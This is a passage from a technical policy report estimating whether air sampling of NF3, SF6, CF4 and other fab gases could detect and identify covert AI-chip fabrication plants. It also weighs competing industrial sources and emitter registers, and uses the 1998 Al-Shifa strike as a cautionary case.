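| SF6 from Fab 7 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

By this measure, a fab like Fab 7 is far too small to detect from hundreds of kilometres away with two stations, as Rigby's team did with CFC-11. Its perfluorocarbon emissions are comparable to the German SF6 emissions, but detecting them would probably require a station about as close as in the German case.

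Collecting data for longer reduces random error but not systematic errors in the wind model. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements, so a source that emits 0.4 times as many molecules needs about six times as many measurements for the same relative precision. Fab 7's SF6 would need about 1,100 times as many.

Both cases also took years. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, but Montzka and colleagues did not publish until 2018, and in 2016 they were still considering whether atmospheric changes were responsible. Researchers in Germany first saw unusual SF6 readings in 2020, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*. They alerted the authorities in 2023, according to osna.fm's *Suspected Leak of Powerful Greenhouse Gas Detected in Southern Germany*, and published the full analysis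 in 2025. During a three-year delay, a fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would process 720,000.

A verification body could work faster than this. The German model already produces estimates for three-month periods, and a team looking for violations would not need to wait for journal publication. It would still need enough days with the wind in the right direction, and then permission to enter the site. In both cases, people on the ground were needed to confirm what was happening at particular sites.

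## Could instruments near a suspected site detect a single fab?

An instrument a few kilometres downwind can easily detect a fab that is too small to show up in national emission totals. If the fab releases 1 tonne of NF3 a year, the concentration 10 km away should rise to nearly three times the background, which a good laboratory could easily measure. At that distance, the same laboratory would probably miss a fab releasing 10 kg a year. Infrared cameras, airborne imagers and satellites are far less sensitive, so collecting air samples is the practical way to detect a single fab from outside its fence.

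### One tonne a year, ten kilometres away

One tonne a year is a reasonable starting estimate for a single fab's NF3 emissions. According to EPA's 2023 electronics data, all the reporting factories together emitted NF3 equivalent to about 0.5 million tonnes of CO2, or roughly 30 tonnes of the gas.

Spread evenly over a year, 1 tonne is 0.032 grams per second. The plume equation from the enrichment example, with the same 5 m/s wind and neutral air, gives:

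*C* = 0.032 / (3.14 × 5 × 570 × 150) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ grams per cubic metre

To convert this to parts per trillion, divide by the mass of a mole of NF3 (71 grams) and by the number of moles in a cubic metre of air (about 41.6 at 20°C):

2.4 × 10⁻⁸ / (71 × 41.6) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹², or 8 ppt

Background NF3 was about 4.2 ppt in mid-2025 and has been rising by roughly 0.35 ppt a year, so it is probably about 4.7 ppt now. The Medusa's repeated measurements scatter by 1.5%, or 0.07 ppt. The fab's plume would therefore be more than 100 times as large as that scatter.

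A much smaller rise would still count as a detection. Western and colleagues describe a filter for AGAGE data that treats a reading as polluted if it exceeds the baseline by more than three times the usual scatter. For NF3, that threshold would be about 0.2 ppt if the instrument were the only source of scatter. The smallest rise that Engel and Meixner counted as part of a real NF3 event at the Taunus Observatory was about 0.3 ppt, which is a better guide to what can be detected in the field.

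The added concentration is proportional to the release. The fab in the earlier example, which used 100 tonnes of NF3 and released 0.29 tonnes, would add 2.3 ppt at 10 km. A fab releasing 10 kg would add 0.08 ppt, about the same as the instrument's scatter. Averaging many samples would reduce the scatter, but detecting the fab would then require knowing the background to within a few hundredths of a ppt.

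Published figures for two American fabs allow the same calculation. An inventory from the Texas regulator, TCEQ, lists annual emissions of 0.27 short tons of NF3 (247 kg) and 0.56 short tons of SF6 (511 kg) for Samsung's fab in Austin. GlobalFoundries' *2024 GHG Summary Report Fab 8* (2025) lists 9.1 tonnes of CF4 and 77 kg of CHF3 for its fab in Malta, New York. The table compares these fabs with the small centrifuge plant, whose release figure comes from Kemp's Capenhurst data.

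| Source and substance | Release a year | Rise at 10 km | Rise as a share of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small centrifuge plant, uranium | 0.07 g | 1.7 femtograms per cubic metre | 0.025% (clean rural air) |
| Hypothetical fab, NF3 | 1 tonne | 8.0 ppt | 170% |
| Worked-example fab, NF3 | 0.29 tonnes | 2.3 ppt | 50% |
| Hypothetical fab, NF3 | 10 kg | 0.08 ppt | 1.7% |
| Samsung Austin, NF3 | 247 kg | 2.0 ppt | 42% |
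| Samsung Austin, SF6 | 511 kg | 2.0 ppt | 16% |
| GlobalFoundries Fab 8, CF4 | 9.1 tonnes | 59 ppt | 65% |

Two things make the fab easier to detect than the centrifuge plant. A tonne of NF3 is about 14 million times the mass of uranium that the centrifuge plant releases, and almost all the NF3 in the air comes from industry, whereas ordinary dust everywhere contains uranium. Even the 10 kg fab raises the NF3 background by a larger percentage than the centrifuge plant raises the uranium background.

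### Distance, wind and timing

Repeating the calculation at other distances gives:

| Distance downwind | 1 tonne a year | 0.29 tonnes a year | 10 kg a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 240 ppt | 69 ppt | 2.4 ppt |
| 10 km | 8.0 ppt | 2.3 ppt | 0.08 ppt |
| 50 km | 1.2 ppt | 0.35 ppt | 0.01 ppt |

The figures for 1 km are probably too high, because the equation assumes a release at ground level and fabs release their exhaust from stacks. If the centre of the plume is at height *H*, the concentration at the ground is multiplied by exp(−*H*²/2σz²). For a height of 50 metres, this leaves 42% of the calculated value at 1 km but 95% at 10 km, where the plume has mixed down to the ground. Samplers just outside the fence could be below most of the gas.

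The figures for 50 km are rough for a different reason. The standard values for plume spread come from experiments over much shorter distances. The German SF6 case provides a check. The same method predicts that a plant releasing 30 tonnes of SF6 a year would raise the concentration 120 km downwind by about 7 ppt. The Taunus Observatory, about that far from the suspected plant, occasionally recorded rises of more than 10 ppt. The agreement is partly luck, since estimates of the plant's emissions differ by a factor of two, but it suggests the equation isn't wildly wrong at long range.

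Weather affects the concentration as much as distance does. Doubling the wind speed halves it. On a sunny afternoon, rising warm air stirs the plume upwards. With standard values for such weather, the estimate for the 1-tonne fab falls from 8 ppt to about 1.9 ppt at the same wind speed. On a clear night with a 2 m/s wind, the plume stays narrow and shallow, and the concentration at 10 km could reach about 150 ppt. Calm nights are the best time to detect a fab. Engel and Meixner left out readings from calm nights when they estimated SF6 emissions, but a team trying only to detect a fab would want to keep them.

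These figures are for the centre of the plume. At 10 km downwind, a sampler 1 km to the side would record about a fifth as much, and one 2 km to the side would record almost nothing. An 11-degree change in wind direction would move the plume about 2 km sideways at that distance.

For the 1-tonne fab, the rise exceeds 0.3 ppt across a strip about 2.9 km wide. If the wind blew equally often from every direction, a fixed station 10 km away would be in that strip about 5% of the time. At one sample every 130 minutes, as at Gosan, it would collect roughly 190 useful samples a year. That is plenty for a permanent station, but a visiting team with a dozen flasks would have to use wind forecasts to stay downwind of the fab.

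If the same tonne escaped during only a tenth of the hours in a year, the concentration in the plume would be ten times as high, 80 ppt, but only about 19 of the station's samples would contain it. For the 10 kg fab, the same change would raise the concentration from 0.08 to 0.8 ppt, making the plume detectable while it lasted. Intermittent release therefore makes detection easier for a station that samples all year but harder for a team that visits for an afternoon.

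Large fabs run many machines day and night, so their total emissions probably vary less than this, except during faults. If all the abatement in the worked example stopped, the fab would release NF3 at a rate of 2 tonnes a year, and the rise at 10 km would go from 2.3 to 16 ppt until somebody fixed the abatement.

### Which instruments are sensitive enough?

Some instruments take in air and measure the gas at one point. Others measure how much infrared light the gas absorbs or emits along a line of sight, and give the result in ppm-metres (ppm·m), the concentration multiplied by the path length. One metre of air containing 1 part per million of the gas gives 1 ppm·m, and so does a kilometre of air containing 1 part per billion.

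| Method | Demonstrated result | Where the instrument was | Access needed near a fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa gas chromatograph | NF3 peaks of 0.3 to 0.5 ppt | Fixed observatory | A place downwind to collect air |
| Simpler gas chromatograph | SF6 repeatable to about 0.1 ppt | Fixed observatory | The same, or roads for a van |
| Open-path laser | SF6 noise of 6 ppt, averaged over a 3 km path for 100 seconds | Outdoors, 1.5 km from a reflector | Line of sight and a site for the reflector |
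| Thermal gas camera | Methane at 100 ppm·m | 1 metre from the gas | A clear view of the stack |
| Airborne imaging | Methane plumes, with most misses below 25 grams per square metre | Aircraft | Permission to fly |
| Satellite | HFC-125 increasing by 3.5 ppt a year | In orbit, measuring air above 11 km | None |

A team can collect air in flasks on a public road near the fab and send them to a laboratory, instead of bringing a Medusa to the site. NF3, SF6 and CF4 keep well in sealed metal containers, and Western and colleagues use archived air from as far back as the 1970s to reconstruct the history of such gases. Upwind and downwind flasks should go to the same laboratory, because the two main calibration scales for SF6 differ by about 0.5%, or 0.06 ppt, which is more than the scatter in the Medusa's measurements.

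An instrument on site can run continuously, but it samples the air only part of the time. At the Taunus Observatory, the Medusa collects each sample over about 20 minutes, and a cycle of two air samples and two standards takes about four hours. A plume that crosses the station for half an hour could pass between samples. The instrument also needs a steady temperature. Engel and Meixner report that NF3 measurements sometimes became less precise, with scatter of up to 2.5%, when the laboratory temperature fluctuated.

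A mobile laboratory can search for the plume instead of waiting for it. At 10 km, the main part of the plume is about 2.3 km wide, so a van driving across it at 50 km/h would spend less than three minutes inside, which is too short for a Medusa sample. The van would need a faster instrument, or the crew would have to park in several places and fill flasks.

Mobile laser instruments already map ammonia and methane from the road. But methane's background is about 1.9 parts per million, about 400,000 times that of NF3, so success with methane does not show how small a concentration of fab gases they could detect. The observatory's older gas chromatograph measured SF6 in near-instant samples with a scatter of up to 1%. A similar instrument in a parked van might do nearly as well if the crew could keep its temperature stable.

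Open-path infrared sensing sends a laser beam through the air to a reflector and measures which wavelengths return weakened. *Standoff Detection of Chemical Plumes Using Swept-ECQCL Remote Detection Technology* (Phillips, Bernacki and Yeak, 2020) describes a field test in New Mexico in November 2019. The laser swept through a range of infrared wavelengths 400 times a second while other researchers released SF6 in a valley. The reflector stood 1.5 km away, so the light travelled 3 km.

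The noise figures in the table come from a later analysis by Phillips, Bernacki and colleagues, *Standoff Infrared Measurements of Chemical Plume Dynamics in Complex Terrain* (2022). The noise was 0.08 ppm·m over one second and the equivalent of 0.018 ppm·m when averaged over 100 seconds. A reflected beam passes through a plume twice, so a fab releasing 1 tonne of SF6 a year would add about 0.044 ppm·m at 1 km, roughly 2.4 times the 100-second noise. To reach three times that noise at the same distance, the fab would have to release about 1.2 tonnes a year, more than twice as much as Samsung's fab in Austin.

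A fab would also be a harder target than the test release. The researchers recorded the air before each release and looked for changes. A fab that runs continuously provides no clean baseline, so the team would have to wait for the wind to move the plume out of the beam. The beam also can't show where along its path the gas is. The laser in this test covered wavelengths from 8.3 to 10.9 micrometres, a range that includes absorption by SF6 but stops just short of the strongest absorption by NF3, at about 11 micrometres.

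Even on a test range, Phillips and his co-authors found it difficult to place the reflector, because it needed a clear line of sight and a spot that a vehicle could reach. On the last day they had to use a path of only 188 metres that crossed a road, and passing vehicles blocked the beam.

In *Real-time stand-off spatial detection and identification of gases and vapor*, Aharoni, Ron and colleagues (2015) used a similar laser to identify CHF3, an etching gas, over a 30-metre round trip. They had released the gas inside a 500-cubic-metre hall, where detection was easier because wind could not carry it away. The 2022 paper cites an experiment that detected SF6 from 5.7 km without a laser, using natural infrared radiation. That range is little guide to detecting a fab unless the cloud was as thin as a fab's plume.

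**Thermal imaging.** A gas camera shows a plume when the gas is warmer or cooler than whatever is behind it. *Gasformer* (2024), a study of methane from livestock, used a commercial camera that needs a difference of at least 3°C. The methane limit in the table applies at a difference of 10°C.

Even at the stack, a fab's exhaust is much more dilute than that. If a single stack 3 metres wide carried 50 cubic metres of air a second and released 1 tonne of NF3 a year, the NF3 concentration would be about 0.2 parts per million, or 0.6 ppm·m across the stack. The camera would do better with a gas that absorbs infrared more strongly than methane, but it would have to be more than 100 times as sensitive to detect this exhaust. Exhaust from a wet scrubber may also be close to the temperature of the surrounding air, which makes it harder to see. A laser like the one in New Mexico could probably measure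 SF6 at the mouth of the stack, but only with access to the roof.

Methane is also the usual target for instruments on aircraft. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) tested software on images from two airborne instruments and found that it mostly missed plumes with little gas per square metre, even if they covered a large area. The comparison with NF3 is crude because the two gases absorb light differently, but seen from above at 1 km, the 1-tonne fab's plume contains about 0.00003 grams of NF3 per square metre, nearly a million times less than the methane level in the table.

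Researchers have also measured SF6 emissions from point sources by flying a thermal imager over them. Whether this could work for a fab depends on its release rate, and 1 tonne a year is only 114 grams an hour. An aircraft would probably be more useful for collecting flasks of air from inside the plume. A laboratory could detect a fraction of a ppt in these samples, as it can in air collected on the ground. The country below would usually have to allow the flight.

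Satellites can observe a state without its permission, but the results so far concern the upper atmosphere. A study of the refrigerant HFC-125, described in the trade publication Refindustry, used satellite data from 2004 to 2024 to measure the gas's worldwide increase at altitudes above 11 km. Ten kilometres downwind, a fab's plume is mostly within a few hundred metres of the ground.

An instrument pointed straight down would have to distinguish the plume from all the NF3 above and below it. At 10 km downwind, the 1-tonne fab would increase the total NF3 between the ground and space by about 4%, in a strip only a kilometre or two wide. Nobody has shown that a satellite can measure NF3 near the ground with close to that precision.

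### Abatement, changes of gas and neighbouring factories

A weak signal could come from a large fab. At the emission rates in the worked example, a fab that emitted 10 kg of NF3 a year would use only about 3.4 tonnes of it, but a larger fab with better abatement could emit the same amount.

Suppliers in Germany delivered NF3 equivalent to 2.7 million tonnes of CO2, about 170 tonnes of gas, mainly to the semiconductor industry, according to osna.fm's *German Companies Cut Sulfur Hexafluoride Usage by 19 Percent*. If 0.29% of this escaped, as in the worked example, the whole country would release about half a tonne a year. The German Environment Agency says NF3 use is rising sharply but that the Taunus Observatory needs to collect data for longer. Emissions may remain low even as use grows, if new fabs have good abatement.

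Measuring several gases makes abatement less of a problem, because abatement removes some gases better than others. The 0.80 tonnes of by-product CF4 from the fab in the worked example would add about 5 ppt at 10 km, more than 50 times the Medusa's scatter for CF4. At Fab 8, CF4 emissions were 118 times CHF3 emissions by mass. A team that measured only CHF3 there would be looking for a rise of 0.6 ppt at 10 km, while CF4 in the same flask would be 59 ppt higher.

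Fabs change their gases and equipment for ordinary reasons such as cost, yield and climate targets. If the worked-example fab switched from in-chamber to remote plasma cleaning, the NF3 concentration in its plume at 10 km would fall from 23 to 2.3 ppt even if it made the same number of chips. Older fabs that still clean with C2F6 might release hardly any NF3. A drop in one gas at a monitoring station is therefore weak evidence that a fab has slowed down.

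A larger plume from a neighbouring factory can hide a fab's plume. Suppose a plant close to the fab releases 10 tonnes of NF3 a year and adds 80 ppt at a station 10 km downwind. If its emissions vary by 10% from day to day, the reading changes by 8 ppt, which is as much as the 1-tonne fab contributes. The plumes of two sources a kilometre apart largely overlap at 10 km, so a station there would have difficulty separating them. At 1 km the plumes are only about 300 metres wide, so samplers can distinguish the two sources when the wind blows across the line between them.

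Sampling upwind as well as downwind helps exclude emissions from more distant sources. If the air contains 6 ppt of NF3 before it reaches the fab and 8 ppt afterwards, the additional 2 ppt entered between the two samplers. This works only if both samplers measure the same body of air, and it cannot distinguish the fab's emissions from those of another factory in the same industrial park.

### How small and how far?

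With a detection threshold of 0.3 ppt and the neutral weather of the earlier examples, a sampler in the centre of the plume could detect a steady NF3 release of about 40 kg a year at 10 km. On a sunny afternoon, the release would have to be about 160 kg a year. A fab releasing 10 kg a year should be detectable within about 4 km. At 1 km, the smallest detectable release falls to a few kilograms a year, depending on the height of the stack. For CF4 and SF6, the smallest detectable releases at 10 km are also tens of kilograms a year.

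At 50 km in neutral weather, a fab would have to emit about 250 kg of NF3 a year to be detected, which is close to what Samsung's fab in Austin emits. A fab that emits as much CF4 as Fab 8 (9.1 tonnes) could produce a measurable peak 100 km away. But over such distances the air will often have passed over other sources, which limit detection more than the instrument does.

A long record without large peaks is also evidence against a steady source nearby. The Taunus Observatory's three NF3 peaks were so small that a steady source of 1 tonne a year is unlikely to have operated within 10 km. The peaks are harder to interpret, because Engel and Meixner found no obvious pattern in where the air had come from.

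## Can releases distinguish an AI-chip fab from other sources?

Measurements outside the fence can sometimes show that a site is an electronics factory, but no known release shows that a fab makes AI chips. Other industries also emit every gas that a sampler is likely to detect downwind of a fab. The traces most closely tied to leading-edge production mostly stay inside the building. A leading-edge fab can also use the same process to make AI accelerators and phone processors.

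### Who else releases these gases

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Projected increases in emissions of high global warming potential fluorinated gases*, estimated China's 2019 emissions of six fluorinated gases by industry. Electrical equipment accounted for 24% of their combined warming effect, chipmaking for 22%, aluminium smelting for 13% and medical uses for 7%. The largest source varies from gas to gas:

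| Gas | Largest source in China, 2019 | Some other sources |
|---|---|---|
| NF3 | Chipmaking | Displays, solar cells, NF3 producers |
| SF6 | Electrical equipment | Medical uses, magnesium, chips, SF6 producers |
| CF4 | Aluminium smelting | Chips, displays, rare-earth metals, producers of SF6 and HCFC-22 |
| C2F6 | Chipmaking | Aluminium smelting, displays, some refrigerants |
| C3F8 | Medical uses | Chips |
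| C4F8 | Chemical plants that use HCFC-22 as a raw material | Chips |

NF3 is the best single indicator of electronics manufacturing. It has no known natural source, and scientists have found no NF3 in air trapped in old Antarctic ice, according to *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023). But nobody seems to have published a breakdown of measured NF3 emissions among chips, displays and solar cells. *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies often overlooked newer industries such as solar-cell manufacturing, so chipmaking's share may be smaller than older inventories suggest.

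Plants that make the gases are another source. Bai and colleagues estimate that China produced 46,000 tonnes of SF6, NF3 and perfluorocarbons in 2024. If 0.1% of that leaked during production, 46 tonnes would escape, more than a large fab such as GlobalFoundries' Fab 7 releases in a year. The NF3 hot spot near the gas plant at Ulsan in South Korea may come from such leaks.

**SF6** is a poor indicator of a chip fab. An and colleagues found that emissions in Chinese provinces correlated with the size of each province's power industry, with a coefficient of 0.83. Meixner and colleagues report that chipmaking accounted for only 3.8% of SF6 emissions in Germany's official inventory for 2022, less than particle accelerators at 4.7%. Fabs also use so much electricity that many have their own high-voltage switchgear, which can leak SF6, so even SF6 traced to a fab might not come from etching.

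**CF4** comes mainly from aluminium smelters. They release it when a smelting cell runs short of alumina, its raw material, and in smaller amounts during normal operation. Smelters are huge and their locations are usually known, so they are fairly easy to rule out near a suspected fab. From hundreds of kilometres away, though, their emissions can easily mask a fab's.

Two etching gases, CHF3 (HFC-23) and C4F8, are also poor evidence of a chip fab because other industries release them. Eastern China released about 5,600 tonnes of CHF3 in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. That is more than 70,000 times the 77 kg that GlobalFoundries reported for its Fab 8 in New York. C4F8 emissions in China are highest in areas with many factories making fluorinated plastics, according to MIT.

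Fabs for memory and older chips use the same families of gases as fabs for AI processors. Memory fabs may also be relevant to an AI agreement, since AI accelerators need large amounts of fast memory.

### Ratios between gases

Different industries release C2F6 and CF4 in different proportions, which helps to tell some of those industries apart. In *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*, Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014) measured plumes from two aluminium smelters in a part of Australia with no chipmaking. They also measured air at the Gosan station from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which make many chips and very little aluminium. The smelters released 0.10 kg of C2F6 for every kilogram of CF4, while the three countries averaged 0.40 kg.

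In a region that has both industries, the overall ratio *R* lies between the two. If *f* is the share of CF4 that comes from electronics, then:

*R* = 0.10 × (1 − *f*) + 0.40 × *f*

so

*f* = (*R* − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10)

*Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* gives an average ratio of 0.28 for eastern China. By this formula, 60% of the region's CF4 came from electronics. In the north-west and south-west, the ratio was close to 0.1, as expected for smelters.

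The 60% is a rough estimate because Kim and colleagues found quite different ratios in the three chipmaking countries. Using Taiwan's ratio of 0.34 instead of 0.40 raises the share to 75%, while using Japan's ratio of 0.51 lowers it to 44%. The method also treats chips and displays as one industry, so it can't distinguish a chip fab from a display factory.

The ratio of C2F6 to CF4 may not even be useful for identifying a modern fab. Many fabs now clean with NF3 instead of C2F6, including the one in the earlier worked example, which released 0.80 tonnes of by-product CF4 a year. Unless other steps formed some C2F6, that fab's ratio would be zero, which is closer to what we would expect from a smelter than from a chip fab.

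Measuring NF3 as well would prevent this mistake, because smelters don't use it. CF4 and NF3 together suggest electronics, while SF6 without either suggests electrical equipment. NF3 with little else might come from a gas producer. These rules work best when one source dominates the plume. In an industrial park, a smelter or a substation next to a display factory could produce almost any combination.

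Distinguishing chip fabs from display or solar-cell factories is harder. Chipmakers probably use more CHF3 and C4F8, because they etch more deep, narrow holes. A plume containing NF3 and both of these gases would therefore be more likely to come from a chip fab. But nobody appears to have tested this on plumes from known factories, and the amounts may be too small to measure reliably. Fab 8's CHF3, for example, would add only about 0.6 ppt at 10 km.

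Emission ratios also change with a fab's equipment. If the fab in the worked example switched from remote to in-chamber plasma cleaning, its ratio of CF4 to NF3 would fall from 2.8 to 0.28. Two fabs making identical chips could therefore have less similar emission ratios than a fab and a display factory with similar equipment.

### Timing and other pollutants

Chip fabs clean their chambers in short bursts, but an outside sampler would have trouble detecting individual bursts. Suppose a fab has 400 chambers and each spends 10% of its time being cleaned. If the cleaning times are independent, about 40 chambers are being cleaned at any moment, give or take six. The fab's total release would vary by only about 15%, and changes in the wind would usually alter the reading by more. Display factories also run continuously and clean their chambers between batches.

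Timing is more useful for linking emissions to a particular site. If a known fab stops for a power cut and NF3 downwind disappears for the same two days, the fab was very likely the source, though this would not show what it was making.

A sensor in the exhaust could record much finer patterns. *Real-Time Monitoring and Quantification of Fluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Semiconductor/Display Manufacturing* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a method for measuring CF4 and NF3 as they leave the process. The method is designed for both chip and display factories because both use these gases.

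Other pollutants help mainly to rule out possible sources. Aluminium smelters burn away carbon electrodes and release sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide along with CF4. A fab's ammonia and solvents are much less helpful, because display factories and many industries outside electronics also use them.

### Possible signs of leading-edge production

If gases can't identify a leading-edge fab, other materials it uses might. Nobody appears to have published a field test of any of the candidates below, so the table is based on how fabs use and capture each material.

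| Candidate | Does it leave the building? | Do older fabs or other industries use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tin from EUV light sources | Very little, since collectors catch most of it | Older fabs have no EUV machines, but tin is common in solder |
| Hafnium | Small amounts, in wastewater and exhaust residues | Yes, including many fabs that are no longer leading-edge |
| Cobalt and ruthenium | Small amounts, mostly in wastewater | Cobalt is common in batteries, and ruthenium in hard disks |
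| Resist residues, including PFAS | Yes, in wastewater | Yes, and many PFAS have other industrial uses |
| Enriched boron and germanium | Very little, since absorbers trap most of it | Yes, in fabs of many generations |

Tin is the candidate most closely tied to advanced lithography. An EUV machine uses up to about 90 kg a year, but if 0.01% of that escaped from the building, the release would be only 9 grams. Ordinary soil contains a few grams of tin per tonne, so the release would soon be indistinguishable from the background. Tin inside a light source's exhaust pipe would be strong evidence of EUV, but an inspector would need access to the machine to sample it. It also wouldn't show that the fab makes AI chips, because makers of advanced memory chips use EUV too.

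There is little of a newer metal such as **hafnium** to find. A layer of hafnium oxide 2 nanometres thick on a 300 mm wafer contains about 1.2 milligrams of hafnium. A fab processing 50,000 wafers a month would put about 0.7 kg of hafnium a year into one such layer on each wafer. That is roughly the amount in 140 tonnes of ordinary soil, assuming 5 grams per tonne. The fab would use more than this because much of the source material never reaches the wafer.

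Chemists might still recognise hafnium from a factory, because natural hafnium nearly always occurs with zirconium, which is about 40 times as abundant by mass. Hafnium with hardly any zirconium must have gone through a purification plant. But makers of aircraft alloys and nuclear control rods also buy purified hafnium, and chipmakers have used it since 2007, so it is a poor sign of today's most advanced chipmaking processes.

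Ruthenium may be a better candidate among the metals because some of the newest processes use it in the wiring and ordinary soil contains extremely little of it. It would be worth testing for ruthenium in sludge from known fabs and from factories that make hard disks, catalysts and electronic components.

**Resist residues** are hard to tie to chipmaking because the PFAS in them have many other sources. *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China’s air, water and soil* links PFOS and PFOA emissions to fluorinated plastics, metal plating, firefighting foam and a pesticide. Chinese PFOS emissions fell by 89% between 2016 and 2021 as rules and technologies changed. An ingredient more specific to EUV resists might be a better marker, but manufacturers keep their recipes secret and change them often, so an investigator would need samples of current resists. Even a match might only show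 that a resist supplier was nearby.

Finding enriched dopants would suggest ion implantation, because pollution does not normally contain them. This could help distinguish a chip fab from a solar factory, which usually adds dopants with heat and has less reason to buy a particular isotope. It would not distinguish a new fab from an old one, since implanters in both can use enriched boron.

Without a marker, total emissions can't distinguish an AI-chip fab from other sources. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), which models fluorinated emissions from making computer hardware, links newer manufacturing processes to higher emissions because they need more etching, lithography and cleaning steps. But an outside sampler measures the whole fab's combined emissions, so a higher reading could mean a more advanced process, more wafers or a broken abatement unit.

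Even a reliable sign of leading-edge production would not show whether a fab was making AI chips. A contract manufacturer can run wafers of phone processors and AI accelerators through the same machines on the same day. The gases, metals and resists can be identical. The main difference is the pattern on the masks, the plates that determine what the lithography machine prints. Inspectors could use the sign to check compliance with a ban on all leading-edge production, but if an agreement restricted only AI chips, they would need designs, production records or the chips themselves.

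### Why the register matters as much as the instrument

Investigators can learn little from a detection until they know which emitters to expect, because lawful sources are so common. Suppose a region has 200 lawful emitters of NF3 and one covert fab. The monitoring network detects every lawful emitter and has an 80% chance of detecting the covert fab. A register lists 90% of the lawful emitters.

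The network will then find 20 lawful sites that investigators can't explain. On average, it will find 0.8 covert fabs. The covert fab therefore makes up this share of the unexplained detections:

0.8 / (20 + 0.8) ≈ 4%

If only 1% of the lawful emitters are missing, there are two unexplained lawful sites, and the share is:

0.8 / (2 + 0.8) ≈ 29%

The last column of the table shows what happens if a better instrument is certain to detect the covert fab.

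| Lawful emitters missing from the register | Unexplained lawful sites | Covert fab's share, 80% chance of detection | Covert fab's share, certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4% | 5% |
| 5% | 10 | 7% | 9% |
| 1% | 2 | 29% | 33% |

Improving the register from 90% to 99% complete raises the share about sevenfold, while a perfect instrument raises it by about a quarter at most. Investigators still need a sensitive instrument, because a complete register doesn't help if the network misses the fab. But a more sensitive network may also detect small lawful emitters that nobody thought to register.

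A good marker could make up for some gaps in the register. Suppose a marker appears at 90% of covert fabs and 10% of other emitters. If the register is 90% complete and investigators look only at unexplained sites with the marker, they would expect 0.72 covert fabs and two lawful sites. Covert fabs would then make up 26% of the sites they look at, up from 4% without the marker.

These figures assume that a covert fab exists. If there is only a one in ten chance of that, the expected number of detections from a covert fab falls from 0.8 to 0.08. Even if only 1% of lawful emitters were missing, about 96% of unexplained detections would then be innocent. A detection might still justify a visit, but it would be a weak basis for an accusation.

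A verification body would need a register of every emitter's address, the gases it uses and the amounts it normally releases. Existing inventories fall far short of this. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* reports that the widely used EDGAR database accounted for only about 24% to 36% of the CF4 emissions inferred from measurements in China during 2011–2021, and 14% to 20% of the C2F6. Its maps use chip factory locations from a Wikipedia list, which is reasonable for comparing regions but not sufficient for such a register.

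Some emitters may be impossible to register. Nobody labelled the German soundproof windows that contain SF6, so officials don't know where they are. NF3 emitters are easier to register because the gas comes mostly from a limited number of factories.

The declared amounts matter because a covert fab could operate next to or inside a registered factory. If the register lists only the factory's name, investigators will attribute all the NF3 to it. They would have a discrepancy to investigate if the factory declared a release of 10 tonnes a year and they reliably measured 15. Emissions from a small fab with good abatement could still fall within the normal variation.

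### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

In August 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, partly because of a chemical trace. It fired cruise missiles at the plant and other targets after terrorists bombed its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. According to Mabrey's *Sudan Plant* for CBS News, US intelligence officials said that soil secretly taken near the plant contained EMPTA, a compound whose only known use was to make nerve gas. An official quoted by The Independent claimed "high confidence" that the plant was producing an ingredient unique to the nerve agent VX.

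The international agency that oversees the chemical weapons ban soon contradicted the claim that EMPTA had no innocent use, according to a New York Times report summarised by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a strongly partisan outlet. The laboratory may also have misidentified the compound. In *Oooops?*, a newsgroup discussion, Bizzigotti (1998) replied to a second-hand account in which a former US Army specialist said that EMPTA could be confused with a related chemical. This is weak evidence of an actual mistake, but the US government did not publish the data that outsiders needed to check the identification.

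The timing was also odd. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that an agent supposedly collected the sample two months before the attack and that a laboratory analysed it a month later. Another laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% after five days. If the compound kept breaking down at that rate, less than one part in ten billion would remain after a month. Cold or dry storage might have slowed the breakdown, but US officials released too few details for anyone to judge.

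After the attack, the plant's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned tests on samples from the ruins. European laboratories looked for EMPTA and for EMPA, the compound it breaks down into, and found neither. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), the samples came from 13 places, including a septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. EMPA probably lasts for years. Rouhi notes that British scientists found a very similar compound in an Iraqi Kurdish village four years after a nerve-gas attack.

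The owner had a stake in the result, and the new samples did not come from the spot where the agent had collected the soil. Even so, the new samples are fairly strong evidence against large-scale production of EMPTA at the plant. They do not show whether the original soil contained EMPTA. Somebody could have spilled it there, brought it from another site or contaminated the sample later. US officials refused to let independent analysts check their evidence, so nobody outside the government could test these explanations.

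The missiles wrecked the production wings of a plant where reporters found thousands of bottles and packets of medicine. The plant's owners sued over what they called "negligent and reckless" analysis of the soil. A US court ruled that the president's decision was immune from such a claim whether or not it was accurate, according to the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America*. A separate claim for compensation failed in 2003. The database's account of that case, *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company and Salah El Din Ahmed Mohammed Idris*, says the plant was later shown to have no ties to terrorists.

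NF3 near a building would be weaker evidence than EMPTA appeared to be in 1998. US officials believed that EMPTA had only one use, whereas NF3 has several that everyone accepts as lawful. A government that acted on an unexplained NF3 reading alone could easily attack or sanction a display factory by mistake.

Enriched uranium has far fewer innocent explanations than NF3, but people and equipment can carry particles of it in from elsewhere, as imported centrifuge parts probably did in Iran. This kind of carry-over is much less likely to explain a plume of NF3, because something upwind of the sampler must have just released it. Investigators still have to identify the factory and determine whether its work is lawful.

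## What could chemical sampling add to inspections under an AI agreement?

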